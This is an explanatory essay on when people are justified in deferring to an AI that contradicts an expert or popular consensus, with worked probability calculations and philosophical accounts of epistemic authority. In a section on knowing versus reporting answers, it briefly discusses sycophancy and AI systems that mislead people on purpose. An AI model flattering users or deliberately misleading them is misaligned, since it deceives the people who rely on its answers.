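# Deferring to an AI that contradicts human consensus: when it is justified, and how to tell whether the AI is right

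## What it means to defer to an AI against a consensus

To defer to a source is to adopt its answer because the source gave it, without verifying the answer oneself. People routinely defer to doctors, encyclopedias and weather forecasts, and now to AI. Usually the AI's answer matches what the relevant experts think, so it hardly matters which of them the user trusts. When it doesn't match, the user has to decide whether the AI could be right and a whole profession, or most of the public, wrong. How hard that is depends largely on what the AI provides along with its answer.

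For about 25 years, most specialists accepted the exponential time hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether the *n* yes-or-no variables in a logical formula can be set to make the formula true. Under the hypothesis, the time any method needs to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with *n*. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis. The company published the proof along with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Two days later, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he had not verified the proof but thought it safe to treat the hypothesis as false.

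Nobody can run a comparable check on a painting. *Masterpiece or cheap copy?* (Holland, 2026) reports that art historians have long broadly agreed that Caravaggio painted two of the three near-identical versions of *The Lute Player*, and that the third, at Badminton House in England, is a copy. In September 2025 the Swiss company Art Recognition announced that its AI gave the Badminton House picture an almost 86% chance of being authentic, and that one of the two accepted versions was probably the copy. The company had trained the model on photographs of undisputed or widely accepted Caravaggios and a contrasting set of imitations, so the model learned what a Caravaggio looks like largely from the judgments of the profession it now contradicts. The model may still be right, but Caravaggio died in 1610 and can't be asked, and there is no list of steps for a computer to check.

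Policy and moral questions are more like the painting than the theorem. An AI might disagree with most economists and conclude that rent control makes housing cheaper in the long run, or disagree with most people and conclude that eating meat is wrong. No program can check either conclusion.

### Consensus, dissent and arbiters

People often defer even when they could in principle check. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow describes giving up on fully understanding the original proof of the PCP theorem, a central result of the field, and trusting its authors and whoever else had read it. A mathematician who works through every line of an AI's proof and finds it sound is not deferring, because she believes the result on the basis of the proof and would believe it just as firmly without knowing who or what wrote it.

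People can rely on a machine without deferring to it. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes deference on hard problems as relying on another entity because we perceive it as more capable than ourselves, and observes that people don't usually regard calculators, maps or clocks as authorities in this sense. They know from experience how far to trust these devices. An AI that attributes a painting is closer to a doctor than to a clock, because its users have seldom seen it give many similar answers that someone then checked.

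An *expert consensus* is an answer that a large majority of the people who study a question accept. A *popular consensus* is an answer that a large majority of the public accepts, whether or not experts share it. Neither has to be unanimous. Bill Gasarch called the exponential time hypothesis "widely believed" in a note from about 2024 that appeared in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). Yet Ryan Williams of MIT, a leading researcher on the subject, had publicly doubted it for years and told AFP that he felt vindicated (*Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026). An AI's answer that contradicts the relevant consensus is a *dissent*, though some experts may agree with it, as Williams's case shows. A *contested question* is one on which informed people disagree, or whose accepted answer is seriously disputed, with no agreed way to settle it.

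The painting has no *arbiter*, meaning a person, procedure or event that both sides accept as settling who was right. Lean comes close to being one for mathematics, but people still have to check that the formal statement matches the intended claim, because a computer can verify a valid proof of a slightly different one (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*). Williams and the two computer scientists who first proposed the hypothesis, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, are helping to organise an independent review. Because the panel includes both believers and a doubter, neither side can easily object to the choice of judges.

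Art historians can't fill that role for *The Lute Player*, because they are a party to the dispute. A second AI doesn't obviously help either, because it may disagree with the first, and anyone deferring to AI would then have to say which one they trust. Euro.cz's *AI jako znalec umění?* reports that one computer analysis found a strong similarity between a Renaissance picture, the de Brécy Tondo, and the work of Raphael, while a system built on a different model came to the opposite conclusion.

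### Believing an answer and acting on it

A person can act on an AI's answer without accepting it, or accept it without acting on it. A patient who sees only a 10% chance that an AI is right about two of her medicines being dangerous together will still ring the pharmacist before taking both, because a phone call takes little effort and wrongly ignoring the warning could do her serious harm.

A person can also believe the AI without doing much differently. A programmer can be certain that the exponential time hypothesis is false and still have no reason to rewrite software because, as Computational Complexity points out, the new algorithm brings no improvement on problems such as finding a travelling salesman's shortest route.

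Institutions confuse the influence of an AI's verdict with its correctness more easily than individuals do. In 2024, Art Recognition supplied an analysis for a Swiss auction house's sale of three works, one of them a watercolour without clear evidence of authorship. According to Euro.cz, the company's head told CNN that the sale was a turning point. The sale shows that an AI's verdict can affect a market, but it can't establish whether the verdict was correct.

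### Four situations

It matters whether the AI contradicts a popular belief or an expert one. Many parents are sure that sugar makes children hyperactive, but controlled trials have not found the effect. An AI that reports this contradicts the parents but not the experts. A user who accepts its answer is in effect deferring to the researchers, and needs to check only that the AI has reported their findings accurately. Looking at a review article is usually enough.

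Believing an AI that contradicts the experts themselves requires much more justification. The Caravaggio verdict is such a case, and so was the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis until somebody checked it. The user can no longer treat the experts' reliability as evidence of the AI's, because the experts think the AI is wrong. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) counts disagreement from a "comparably reliable" human or AI authority among the reasons to withhold deference or reconsider it. That is sensible, but it is hard to judge whether the AI and the experts are comparably reliable. If the AI is far more reliable than the experts on questions of this kind, their disagreement shouldn't stop anyone from deferring to it, and if it is far less reliable, there was already no case for deferring.

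Sometimes the experts are split and the AI supports one side. Museums in Turin and Philadelphia each own a version of *Saint Francis Receiving the Stigmata* attributed to Jan van Eyck. Infobae's *Polémica en torno a dos obras Jan van Eyck* (2026) reported that Art Recognition's model rejected both attributions, with 91% certainty for the Philadelphia picture and 86% for the one in Turin, while the Van Eyck specialist Maximiliaan Martens said that historians had reached no consensus on either. Deferring to the AI is easier to justify here in one respect, because it overrules no settled judgment. But a split that has lasted for decades also suggests that the evidence is thin, which makes 91% certainty hard to justify. Martens objected that Van Eyck's brushstrokes are barely visible even under a microscope, that only about 25 surviving paintings are attributed to him, and that both versions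 of the *Saint Francis* have been damaged and retouched. These would be reasons to doubt the model's confidence whichever side it had supported.

Van Eyck also ran a workshop, so whether he painted it may have no clear yes-or-no answer. The difficulty can be deeper for moral questions, because people dispute whether they have correct answers at all. Some philosophers hold that moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks, and others deny it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has considered building a superintelligent AI that would work out what is morally right and do it. According to Productivity Readers' *Superintelligence* (2020), a chapter summary, if the AI found no suitable non-relative truths about moral rightness, it would instead follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" (roughly, what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer) or shut itself down.

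The fallback is justified because an AI can't be more accurate than people about a question that has no correct answer. It might still be better than a person at working out what that person's own values imply, but someone who defers to it on that point is accepting a claim about their values, not about right and wrong.

### Bostrom's principle and what it assumes

Bostrom also gives the most direct argument for deferring to an AI. In *Superintelligence* (2014, p. 211), he sets out the principle of epistemic deference, which is that we should defer to a superintelligence's opinion whenever feasible because its beliefs would be more likely than ours to be true. He is referring to an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field. *Principle of epistemic deference*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, describes the principle as a rule of thumb.

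If the premise is true, the rule is hard to fault, at least as a rule about what to believe. When one source is more likely than another to be right about a question, and you know nothing else that bears on it, siding with the less reliable source makes you more likely to be wrong. But the argument depends on the premise, which Bostrom qualified with "probably" and "on most topics", and the conclusion drops both qualifications. A source can be more reliable than human beings on most topics and still be less reliable on the topic at hand.

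One might dismiss this concern for a superintelligence, but whether the premise holds for the AI systems people use now is in dispute, and somebody has to establish it for the kind of question being asked. Whether it holds also depends on who "we" are. Lange adopts a definition of epistemic authority on which a source is an authority *for* a particular person, in a particular domain, at a particular time, because it actually is in a substantially better position than that person to know. The same program could therefore be an authority on Caravaggio for a tourist but not for a curator. But the tourist's ignorance is no evidence against the curator, so a tourist who has to choose between the program and the curator needs to know how the program compares with curators.

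An AI's good results in one domain don't automatically carry over to another. *Rembrandt through the eyes of the machine* (Arias–Rosales, Wheelock and colleagues, 2026) reports an AI method for attributing Rembrandts that reached up to 95.8% accuracy when it was highly confident. That is a reason to take such a method seriously about Rembrandt, but a much weaker reason to believe a different company's model about Van Eyck, who left far fewer pictures to learn from. Results are uneven even within mathematics. When OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open problems in October 2026, *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) noted that the AI had solved under 10% of the problems given to it. The figure doesn't measure how many of the solutions are sound, since an unsolved problem is not a wrong answer, but it does show that a spectacular success on one problem is a poor guide to the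 next. Lange requires users to keep assessing an AI's reliability instead of assuming it, and to hold back when a question lies outside the domain in which anyone has validated the system.

### Knowing an answer and reporting it

Bostrom's principle has a second gap because it is about the AI's beliefs, but users see only its output. Here, an AI "knows" an answer, in a thin sense that implies nothing about consciousness, if it would give that answer when nothing pushes its output toward a different one. Often something does, and the best-known example is *sycophancy*, an AI's tendency to agree with the user instead of giving the answer it otherwise would. *good ai epistemics as an offramp from the intelligence* describes sycophancy as a collapse toward telling users what they want to hear right now. A developer might also train a system to avoid unpopular conclusions, and a system with aims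 of its own might mislead people on purpose.

It is easy to underestimate how much accuracy is lost when an AI doesn't always state its best answer. Suppose that an AI's best answers to certain yes-or-no questions are right 90% of the time, and that it states its best answer in 80% of conversations and the opposite in the other 20%. If it is equally likely to state the opposite whether its best answer is right or wrong, its stated answers are right 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. A user who knew only the 90% figure would trust the AI too much.

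An AI that contradicts the consensus may still be flattering its user, since some users already disagree with the majority. If someone asks why art historians have got *The Lute Player* so badly wrong, a sycophantic system may well dissent from the art historians just to please that user. A checkable proof avoids this problem because its validity doesn't depend on what produced it or why.

### Degrees of belief, base rates and calibration

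In most of these cases, people can believe an AI to some degree, which can be expressed as a probability. Someone who gives a claim a 75% chance would consider 75 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true. In the experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), some participants had given an outcome a chance of 10% or less before receiving an AI recommendation that pointed to it. Their average estimate then rose from 2.5% to 31.8%. They gave the AI considerable weight but, on average, still thought it more likely to be wrong than right. It is disputed whether people should move partway like this or let a better source's answer replace their own reasons entirely, which philosophers call preemption.

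A *base rate* is how often something happens in a whole class of cases. Someone who knew only that a problem was on OpenAI's list, for example, should have given the AI less than one chance in ten of solving it. But the choice of class can make a base rate misleading. In Computational Complexity, Gasarch looked back at four conjectures that had seemed true, of which AI had proved one and refuted three. Gasarch was writing about them because AI had just settled them, so we can't infer from them how often computer scientists' conjectures fail in general.

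*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and results. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days they give an 80% chance of rain. If Art Recognition's model is well calibrated, about 86 of every 100 paintings it rates at 86% are authentic.

Even that would not settle whether to defer to the model on the Badminton House *Lute Player*. Suppose art historians also accept 90 of those 100 paintings but reject the other ten, and the model is right on 84 of the 90 and two of the ten. It is then right 86 times in 100, exactly as its stated confidence implies, but wrong in eight of the ten cases where it contradicts the historians. The relevant figure is its *accuracy on disagreements*, which is the share of cases in which the AI is right, counting only those where it contradicts the consensus.

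## Calculating who is probably right when an AI and a consensus disagree

People seldom know directly how accurate an AI is when it disagrees with a consensus, because measuring this takes a large collection of disagreements that were later settled. They usually have to calculate it from how often the AI and the consensus are each right on questions of the relevant kind, which is easier to estimate. The result also depends on how often the two make the same mistakes.

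### Two possible answers

Suppose an AI and the expert consensus each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 95% of them and the consensus on 90%. Suppose also, for now, that they have *independent errors*, meaning that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. The consensus is wrong on 100 questions, and the AI gets 95 of those right. The consensus is right on the other 900, and the AI gets 45 of those wrong. Because there are only two possible answers, the two disagree whenever exactly one of them is right, which happens on 140 questions. The AI is right on 95 of those, or about 68%.

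In general, if the AI is right with probability *a* and the consensus with probability *c*:

P(AI right, given that they disagree) = *a*(1 − *c*) / [*a*(1 − *c*) + *c*(1 − *a*)]

The same calculation is simpler in odds. A source that is right 95% of the time has odds of 95 to 5, or 19 to 1, of being right, and one that is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1. Dividing the AI's odds by the consensus's gives 19/9, or about 2.1 to 1 in the AI's favour, which is 68% again. If the AI's accuracy stays the same but the consensus is right 99% of the time, the consensus's odds are 99 to 1. The AI's odds in a disagreement then fall to 19/99, which gives it only about a 16% chance of being right.

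Odds are also the standard way to weigh more than two judges. *Elements of Game Theory* (2015) reports that the best way to combine independent votes is to weight each voter by the logarithm of their odds of being right, which amounts to multiplying the odds of everyone on the same side. An AI with odds of 19 to 1 outweighs one expert with odds of 9 to 1. If two such experts independently reach the same opposing answer, their combined odds are 81 to 1, and the AI's chance of being right falls to 19%.

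Disagreement lowers the chance that the AI is right. In the first calculation, that chance fell from 95% to 68%. If errors are independent, it falls whenever the consensus is right more than half the time, even if the AI is more accurate than the consensus. But the AI is more likely to be wrong than right only when the consensus is more accurate than the AI (*c* > *a*). Someone who argues that an AI must be wrong because experts disagree with it is therefore assuming that the experts are more accurate on this kind of question, which needs its own justification.

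The formula averages over all disagreements, but the AI's chance of being right can depend heavily on which side said yes. Suppose that one in ten of the paintings owners submit as Caravaggios is authentic, and that the AI (95%) and the historians (90%) are each as accurate on real Caravaggios as on false ones. Among 1,000 paintings, the AI will accept about 50 that the historians reject, and 19% of those will be authentic. It will reject about 90 that the historians accept, and 95% of those will be fakes. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, points out that a formula by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet for the chance that a majority verdict is correct similarly leaves out how probable the verdict was before anyone voted.

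### More than two answers

When a question has several possible answers, the AI and the experts can disagree and both be wrong. How often that happens depends on how their wrong answers are distributed. *Data Fusion* (2015), which deals with conflicting databases, makes the simplest assumption, that a source's errors are spread evenly across the wrong answers. Under this assumption, on four-option questions, an AI that is right 95% of the time and a consensus that is right 90% of the time are both wrong on five questions in 1,000, and they pick different wrong options in two-thirds of those cases. When they disagree, the AI is right about 66% of the time, the consensus 31%, and neither 2%.

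That hardly changes the picture, but only because both sources are so accurate. Suppose the questions are harder, with ten possible wrong answers each, and the AI is right half the time and the experts 40% of the time. When they disagree, the AI is right in 39% of cases, the experts in 26%, and neither in 35%. The AI is more likely to be right than the experts, but it is still probably wrong. Historical and economic explanations are often like this because there are many ways to get them wrong. An AI that shows the accepted explanation is mistaken hasn't shown that its own is correct.

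In practice, errors are rarely spread evenly among the wrong answers. If one wrong answer is more tempting than the others, the AI and the experts will tend to both choose it. Cases where neither is right then make up a smaller share of the disagreements, but only because more of them are cases where the AI and the experts agree.

### Errors that the AI and the experts share

Assuming that an AI and human experts err independently is convenient but usually wrong, because language models learn from text that experts wrote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that even sources that never influence each other can err together, because they rely on the same evidence, concepts and methods. For example, a forged document that misleads historians may well mislead the AI too.

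To allow for this, let *q* be the probability that both are right. The AI alone is right with probability *a* − *q*, and the consensus alone with probability *c* − *q*, so the odds that the AI rather than the consensus is right are (*a* − *q*)/(*c* − *q*). If their errors are independent, *q* is *a* × *c*, which is 0.855 when *a* is 95% and *c* is 90%. The table, which covers yes-or-no questions, compares this value with a *q* of 0.88.

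| Out of 1,000 questions | Independent errors (*q* = 0.855) | Shared errors (*q* = 0.88) |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 855 | 880 |
| Only the AI right | 95 | 70 |
| Only the consensus right | 45 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 30 |
| AI's accuracy on disagreements | 68% | 78% |

Sharing errors removes 25 disagreements from each side. That is about a quarter of the 95 in which the AI is right but more than half of the 45 in which the consensus is right, so the AI is right in a larger share of those that remain. For fixed accuracies, shared errors always strengthen the case for the more accurate source. They can't change which source is favored, because the difference between *a* − *q* and *c* − *q* is always *a* − *c*.

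If *q* reaches its maximum of 0.90, the consensus is never right alone, and the AI is right in every disagreement. Disagreement would then be evidence for the AI, since it would raise the AI's chance of being right from 95% to 100%. This is an exception to the rule that disagreement counts against an AI, and in this example it requires a *q* above about 0.897.

Researchers who evaluate medical tests face the same problem when two tests can fail on the same patients. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* measures the dependence between two tests as the rate at which both are correct minus the product of their accuracies, separately for healthy and diseased animals. Correlation is a more familiar measure of this dependence. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and AI models tried to detect synthetic images among possible legal evidence, and the correlation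 between whether a person was right and whether a model was right was between 0.26 and 0.34. In the table, a *q* of 0.88 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.38, slightly above that range.

Sometimes an AI's errors are nearly independent of the consensus's errors. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compared two fine-tuned language models, working together, with the majority vote of 48 experts on 89 management pitches. The AI was right on 63% of them and the experts on 42%. Both were right on 24 pitches, close to the 23 or so expected if their errors were independent. The AI alone was right on 32 and the experts alone on 13, so when exactly one side was right, it was the AI 71% of the time. The formula that assumes independence predicts 70%.

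*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analyses seven clinical datasets, including one in which 21 endoscopists diagnosed colorectal lesions from video clips. The endoscopists were right 77% of the time before seeing the AI tool's answer, and the AI was right 73% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the AI would have been right in 45% of the disagreements. It was right in 42%, because their errors overlapped more than independent errors would, which favoured the doctors. These were individual doctors, but the same calculation applies to a consensus.

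Shared errors can still mislead. They helped the AI in the table only because the table gave both accuracies in advance. In practice, people often judge an AI by how well it agrees with experts, and shared errors inflate that agreement. Suppose an AI and a profession are each right on only 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions, and both right on the same 78%. They will agree 96% of the time. An observer who assumed they were equally accurate and had independent errors would conclude that each was right about 98% of the time.

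Shared errors also mean that anyone who misjudges which source is better will be wrong in a larger share of disagreements. If the 95% in the table belonged to the consensus and the 90% to the AI, the AI would be right in 32% of disagreements with independent errors but only 22% with shared ones. The number of questions on which both are wrong would rise from five to 30, and no disagreement would reveal those mistakes. Consulting more AI systems may not help much. In simulations for *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), a moderate correlation made a panel unanimously wrong about once in 2,000 questions instead of once in 20 million.

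### Noticing only the surprising answers

People are more likely to remember or pass on an AI's answer when it contradicts the experts. But answers that contradict a reliable consensus are very unrepresentative of what an AI produces.

If an AI is right on 97% of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, a consensus is right on 99%, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 39 questions. The AI will be right on about ten of those and wrong on the rest, or about three out of four. Those ten correct answers might still be the most valuable ones it gives, which is a good reason to investigate all the disagreements without assuming the AI is right in each case.

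Asking an AI the same question repeatedly and keeping any answer that contradicts the consensus can make that answer less likely to be right. In the earlier example, the AI is right 95% of the time and the consensus 90% of the time. Here, a user asks each of 1,000 questions five times, and the AI's mistakes are assumed to vary at random between attempts. On the 100 questions where the consensus is wrong, a correct dissent is almost certain to appear. On the 900 where it is right, the chance of at least one mistaken dissent is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, so about 204 of those questions produce one. The user therefore has dissents on about 304 questions, of which 33% are right, compared with 68% when asking once. With ten attempts per question, the figure is 22%.

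Real systems' answers don't vary quite so freely. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol four attempts at each of 116 expert-vetted physics problems in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* On average, 79% of its attempts were right, and it solved 91% of the problems at least once. If it had always repeated its first answer, both figures would have been 79%. If its attempts had been independent and the problems equally hard, it would have solved nearly all of them at least once. So its errors partly persist, but asking again sometimes produces a different answer, and a user who wants a particular answer has some chance of getting it.

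The calculation should count every answer the AI gave, including those that agreed with the experts. Even then, five matching answers are not five independent pieces of evidence. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* explains that repeating a medical test leads to an accurate diagnosis only if the results are independent of each other given the patient's true condition. Similarly, asking an AI again doesn't help if it misreads the question for the same reason every time.

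### Estimating the two accuracies

An overall test score is a poor substitute for *a* because disagreements aren't spread evenly over the test. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 questions are easy and 100 are hard. The AI is right on 99% of the easy questions and 79% of the hard ones, or 97% overall. The consensus is right on 99.5% and 95%, or about 99% overall. Almost two-thirds of the disagreements then come from the hard questions. The overall scores imply that the AI is right in a quarter of its disagreements with the consensus, but on the hard questions it is right in only about one in six. In another field, the overall scores could instead understate the AI's chances on a topic where the experts were unusually weak.

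One system's record against human labels can differ widely between tasks, even when they all involve judging whether one text is consistent with another. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had four language models of the time re-label test items from four datasets. Where the models together contradicted the original label, two of the paper's authors judged which label was right without knowing the source of either. By their count, the models were right in about 62% of the disagreements in a dataset of dialogues but only about 28% in a dataset of paraphrases. Newer models would do better.

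Test scores also penalize an AI for every mistake in the *answer key* (the answers treated as correct when a test is scored). If one answer in ten in the key is wrong, a perfect AI scores 90%. Ansari and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-Sol scored 47% on the physics questions of a well-known test, Humanity's Last Exam, and 79% after experts had removed flawed questions and corrected the grading. The two scores cover different sets of questions, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much the test's flaws lowered the score. But when physicists examined 98 questions on which all of the model's attempts had been marked wrong, they blamed the model for only eight and the test for 86. The test's flaws included ambiguous questions as well as wrong answers in the key, so the model wasn't necessarily right on all 86.

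The result is different when the answer key is more accurate. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) rechecked the multiple-choice questions that at most one AI model had answered correctly in several statistics exams, and found two mistakes in the keys. The other questions were either hard or depended on an image or an earlier question that the models couldn't use.

How often an AI and a consensus disagree doesn't show which is more accurate. A disagreement rate of 14% fits an AI that is right 95% of the time and a consensus that is right 90% of the time, but it fits the reverse equally well. Neither side can settle the question by assuming that it is right whenever they disagree. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2006) illustrates this with two friends who consider themselves equally good judges, watch a long series of horse races, and often disagree about which horse won. If one of them assumed each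 time that she was probably right, she would end up convinced that she was the better judge without having checked a single result. Experts who score an AI as wrong whenever it contradicts them make the same mistake, as do enthusiasts who score it as right.

The missing evidence has to come from outside the dispute, though it needn't be perfect. In *When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?*, Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks consider a new medical test that is supposedly better than the accepted one. They suggest using a "fair umpire", a third test that makes mistakes but doesn't favour either of the others. If the umpire's accuracy is known, we can calculate how often the AI is right. For example, if the umpire is right 80% of the time, whichever side is right, and agrees with the AI in 60% of disagreements, the AI must be right in about two-thirds of them, because 0.8 × 2/3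 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6. Such an umpire is hard to find for a contested question.

Even good estimates of *a* and *c* support only a policy of always siding with the more accurate source, which can never do better than that source. To do better, people must recognise when the less accurate source is right, and Campagner and colleagues found mixed results on whether they can. In four of their seven datasets, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and in all four, clinicians who kept their own answer when the AI disagreed were wrong more often than right. In one of these, on bleeding in the gut, they were wrong 649 times and right 410 times. The AI was simulated in all four studies, so its mistakes may have been harder or easier to spot than a real AI's. With a real AI tool for colorectal lesions, endoscopists who kept their own answer when it disagreed were right 954 times and wrong 251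 times. Those who switched to the AI's answer were also right more often than not, and the final diagnoses were 80% accurate, better than either the endoscopists or the AI alone.

### Confidence and the strength of the consensus

An AI's stated confidence in an answer is an estimate of *a* for that answer. If Art Recognition's 86% for the Badminton House *Lute Player* is well calibrated, the AI's odds of being right are about 6 to 1 before considering what historians think. If historians who are right about 90% of such pictures disagree, and their errors are independent of the AI's, the AI's chance of being right falls to about 41%. At 99% confidence, it would be 92%. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) analyses a more general version of this rule, which combines the model's probability for each answer with the human's record of mistakes. Nahum and colleagues found that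 their models' confidence was informative. When the models were more than 95% confident in an answer that contradicted the original label, the label was wrong more than two-thirds of the time.

But the rule can count the experts twice. A language model has usually read what the experts think, and may have already taken their disagreement into account in reaching 86%. If it did so correctly, 86% is the final answer, and dividing by the experts' odds would be a mistake. Elga makes a similar distinction about a weather forecaster. Someone who fully trusts the forecaster's judgment should adopt her probability if she knows everything they know, but should adjust it if she doesn't know that they have been secretly seeding the clouds. Users can seldom tell whether an AI has taken expert opinion into account, so an AI that gives a probability would be more useful if it also said what the probability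 would have been without the experts' views.

The strength of a consensus is harder to convert into a value of *c*, because the percentage of experts who support a claim is not the probability that it is true. In Condorcet's model, where each expert votes independently and has the same chance of being right, the probability that the majority is right depends on the number of votes by which it wins. If 100 experts are each right 60% of the time and split 60 to 40, the margin is 20, and the odds that the majority is right are 1.5²⁰, or more than 3,000 to 1. By this calculation, no AI with a realistic error rate should ever be believed over even a narrow majority of a large profession.

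The independence assumption again fails, because experts in a field read the same studies. If those studies are misleading, adding more experts doesn't help. In a more realistic model described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, as a majority grows very large, its accuracy approaches the probability that the shared evidence points the right way, plus half the probability that it points neither way. If the evidence in a field misleads everyone 5% of the time, *c* can't exceed 95%, however many experts agree. *Fusing Data with Correlations* (2015) gives a small example in which four of five databases support a claim that has only a 37% chance of being true, largely because three of the databases tend to make the same errors.

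A majority vote for a claim can be evidence against it. List shows that the margin is not a reliable guide when experts are better at recognising true claims than false ones. For example, if each expert accepts a true claim 90% of the time and a false one 40% of the time, about 90 out of 100 experts should accept a true claim and about 40 should accept a false one. If 60 accept it, the vote is better explained by the claim being false. An AI that rejected the claim would therefore probably be right, even though most of the experts accepted it.

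Where records exist, it is safer to set *c* from how often majorities of a given size have been right on similar questions. If 99% majorities have been right 98% of the time, an AI with 95% accuracy has a 28% chance of being right when it disagrees with one. If 60% majorities have been right 70% of the time, the same AI has an 89% chance of being right against one of those. The 89% figure is probably too high, because questions that split the experts tend to be hard for an AI too. If the AI's accuracy on those questions is only 75%, its chance of being right falls to 56%.

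## Philosophical accounts of how much weight a better-informed source deserves

Comparing the track records of the AI and the experts leaves out the person choosing between them, who often has an opinion too, and reasons for it. A patient may have noticed that her symptoms come on only after meals, and a curator may have read a letter that mentions the painting. Philosophers disagree about whether people should still count such reasons after hearing from a source that is usually better than they are.

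### Replacing one's own reasons

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the idea of *preemption* mainly to explain political authority, and Linda Zagzebski later built a theory of belief on it. On her account, as Jäger (2022) explains in *Epistemic Authority*, an authority's belief on a question is a reason that replaces a person's other reasons instead of being added to them. The person needn't forget those reasons, but she should stop basing her belief on them. She should treat someone as an authority when she conscientiously judges that believing them is more likely to give her the truth than working it out herself.

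The main argument for preemption concerns track records. Suppose an AI is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions of some kind and a user is right on 70%, with independent errors. Out of 1,000 questions, they will disagree on 340, and the AI will be right on 270 of those. A user who always adopts the AI's answer is right 900 times. If she instead keeps her own answer in a quarter of the disagreements, without knowing which ones the AI got wrong, she loses about 68 correct answers and gains about 18, so she is right only 850 times. Raz concluded that a person can match an authority's record only by letting its judgement replace her own entirely.

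The argument fails if she can tell which cases are exceptions. Suppose she sometimes has a document that the AI hasn't seen. She has one in half of the 70 disagreements where she is right, and in a tenth of the 270 where the AI is right. If she overrules the AI only when she has a document, she gains 35 correct answers, loses 27, and is right 908 times. But if she had a document in a fifth of the cases where the AI is right, she would lose 54 and be right 881 times. She would then do better by never overruling the AI.

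A sign that the AI is wrong is therefore worth acting on only if it is nearly four times as common in disagreements where the AI is wrong as in those where it is right (270/70). If the AI is right 99% of the time, the sign must be about 42 times as common. A person's strong feeling of being right is unlikely to meet that standard, because people feel the same way about many of their mistakes.

Direct observation can justify departing from an expert's view. Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann, who defend preemption, discuss an astronomer who predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, and a layperson who looks up on a clear evening and sees no comet. They agree that she should count what she saw, but say that the question has then left the astronomer's domain of authority. Jäger replies that, by the same reasoning, the astronomer would lose authority over the question even if the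 layperson saw the comet. Jäger's objection seems right, but both sides accept that she can rely on what she saw.

### Adding the source's answer to one's own reasons

Jennifer Lackey, Katherine Dormandy and Jäger have defended different forms of the *total evidence view*, on which people should treat an authority's answer as a weighty reason and add it to their own reasons. Dormandy argues that an authority's belief and a separate reason together support a claim better than the authority's belief alone, provided that neither makes the other less likely.

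The track-record argument leaves this out because it is based only on counts of right and wrong answers. Suppose the user starts with no view either way, and an AI that is right 90% of the time answers yes. The odds are now 9 to 1 in favour of yes. If her own judgement, which is right 70% of the time, also favours yes, the odds rise to 21 to 1, or about 95%. If it favours no, they fall to 27 to 7, or about 79%. She sides with the AI both times, so her record is the same as if she had ignored her own view. But a doctor who would operate only if at least 85% sure of a diagnosis would operate at 95% and wait at 79%.

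Defenders of preemption answer that the AI has probably considered the user's reasons already, so adding them counts them twice. Jäger doubts this, because knowing that an authority holds a belief partly for some reason isn't the same as having that reason. If the AI gives a probability that already reflects a reason, the user shouldn't count that reason again, just as with the experts' opinions. But if the AI says only yes or no, the same reason can still help her judge whether the AI's probability was only just high enough for a yes.

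There is also a practical case for full deference, which Worsnip sets out in *Deference to Experts*. An ideal reasoner might give her own assessment the small weight it deserves, but real people tend to give theirs too much, so they may do better by giving it none. This argument seems most persuasive when someone can't assess the evidence at all. Worsnip gives the example of a person without technical training who tries to work out from raw climate data whether humans are warming the planet, which is the wrong way to go about it even if she gets the right answer.

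Lackey's best-known objection to full deference is that an authority may say something absurd. Zagzebski accepts that a patient should stop treating her doctor as an authority if the doctor tells her to take 4,000 pills a day. Worsnip thinks the objection is weaker against deferring to a consensus than against deferring to a single expert, because it is hard to imagine most genuine experts agreeing on something obviously absurd, and because some scientific truths are very counterintuitive. This counts against a dissenting AI. If its answer looks absurd to both a layperson and the experts, the layperson has much more reason to suspect a mistake than if the experts had given the same answer.

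Preemption doesn't settle which authority a layperson should follow, though. A tourist could replace her own opinion about *The Lute Player* with either the AI's verdict or the historians'. Grundmann accepts that laypeople can use general evidence, including disagreement from other authorities, to decide whether to keep treating a source as an authority. So when an AI contradicts a consensus, defenders of preemption and of the total evidence view both have to compare the two sources.

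### Lange's conditions for deferring to an AI

Lange applies the total evidence view to AI and worries that an AI's good record will lead users to assume it has already considered whatever they know. Users are also less likely to notice an AI's mistakes, because it doesn't hesitate as an unsure doctor would and often can't give its reasons. Language models are a partial exception to the last point, because they can give reasons and probabilities on request, although the reasons may not be what produced the answer.

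Lange's rule is that users should defer to an AI that qualifies as an authority unless one of four conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the AI.
- There is evidence that the AI is systematically biased or keeps making similar errors.
- A comparably reliable authority, human or AI, disagrees with it.
- The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

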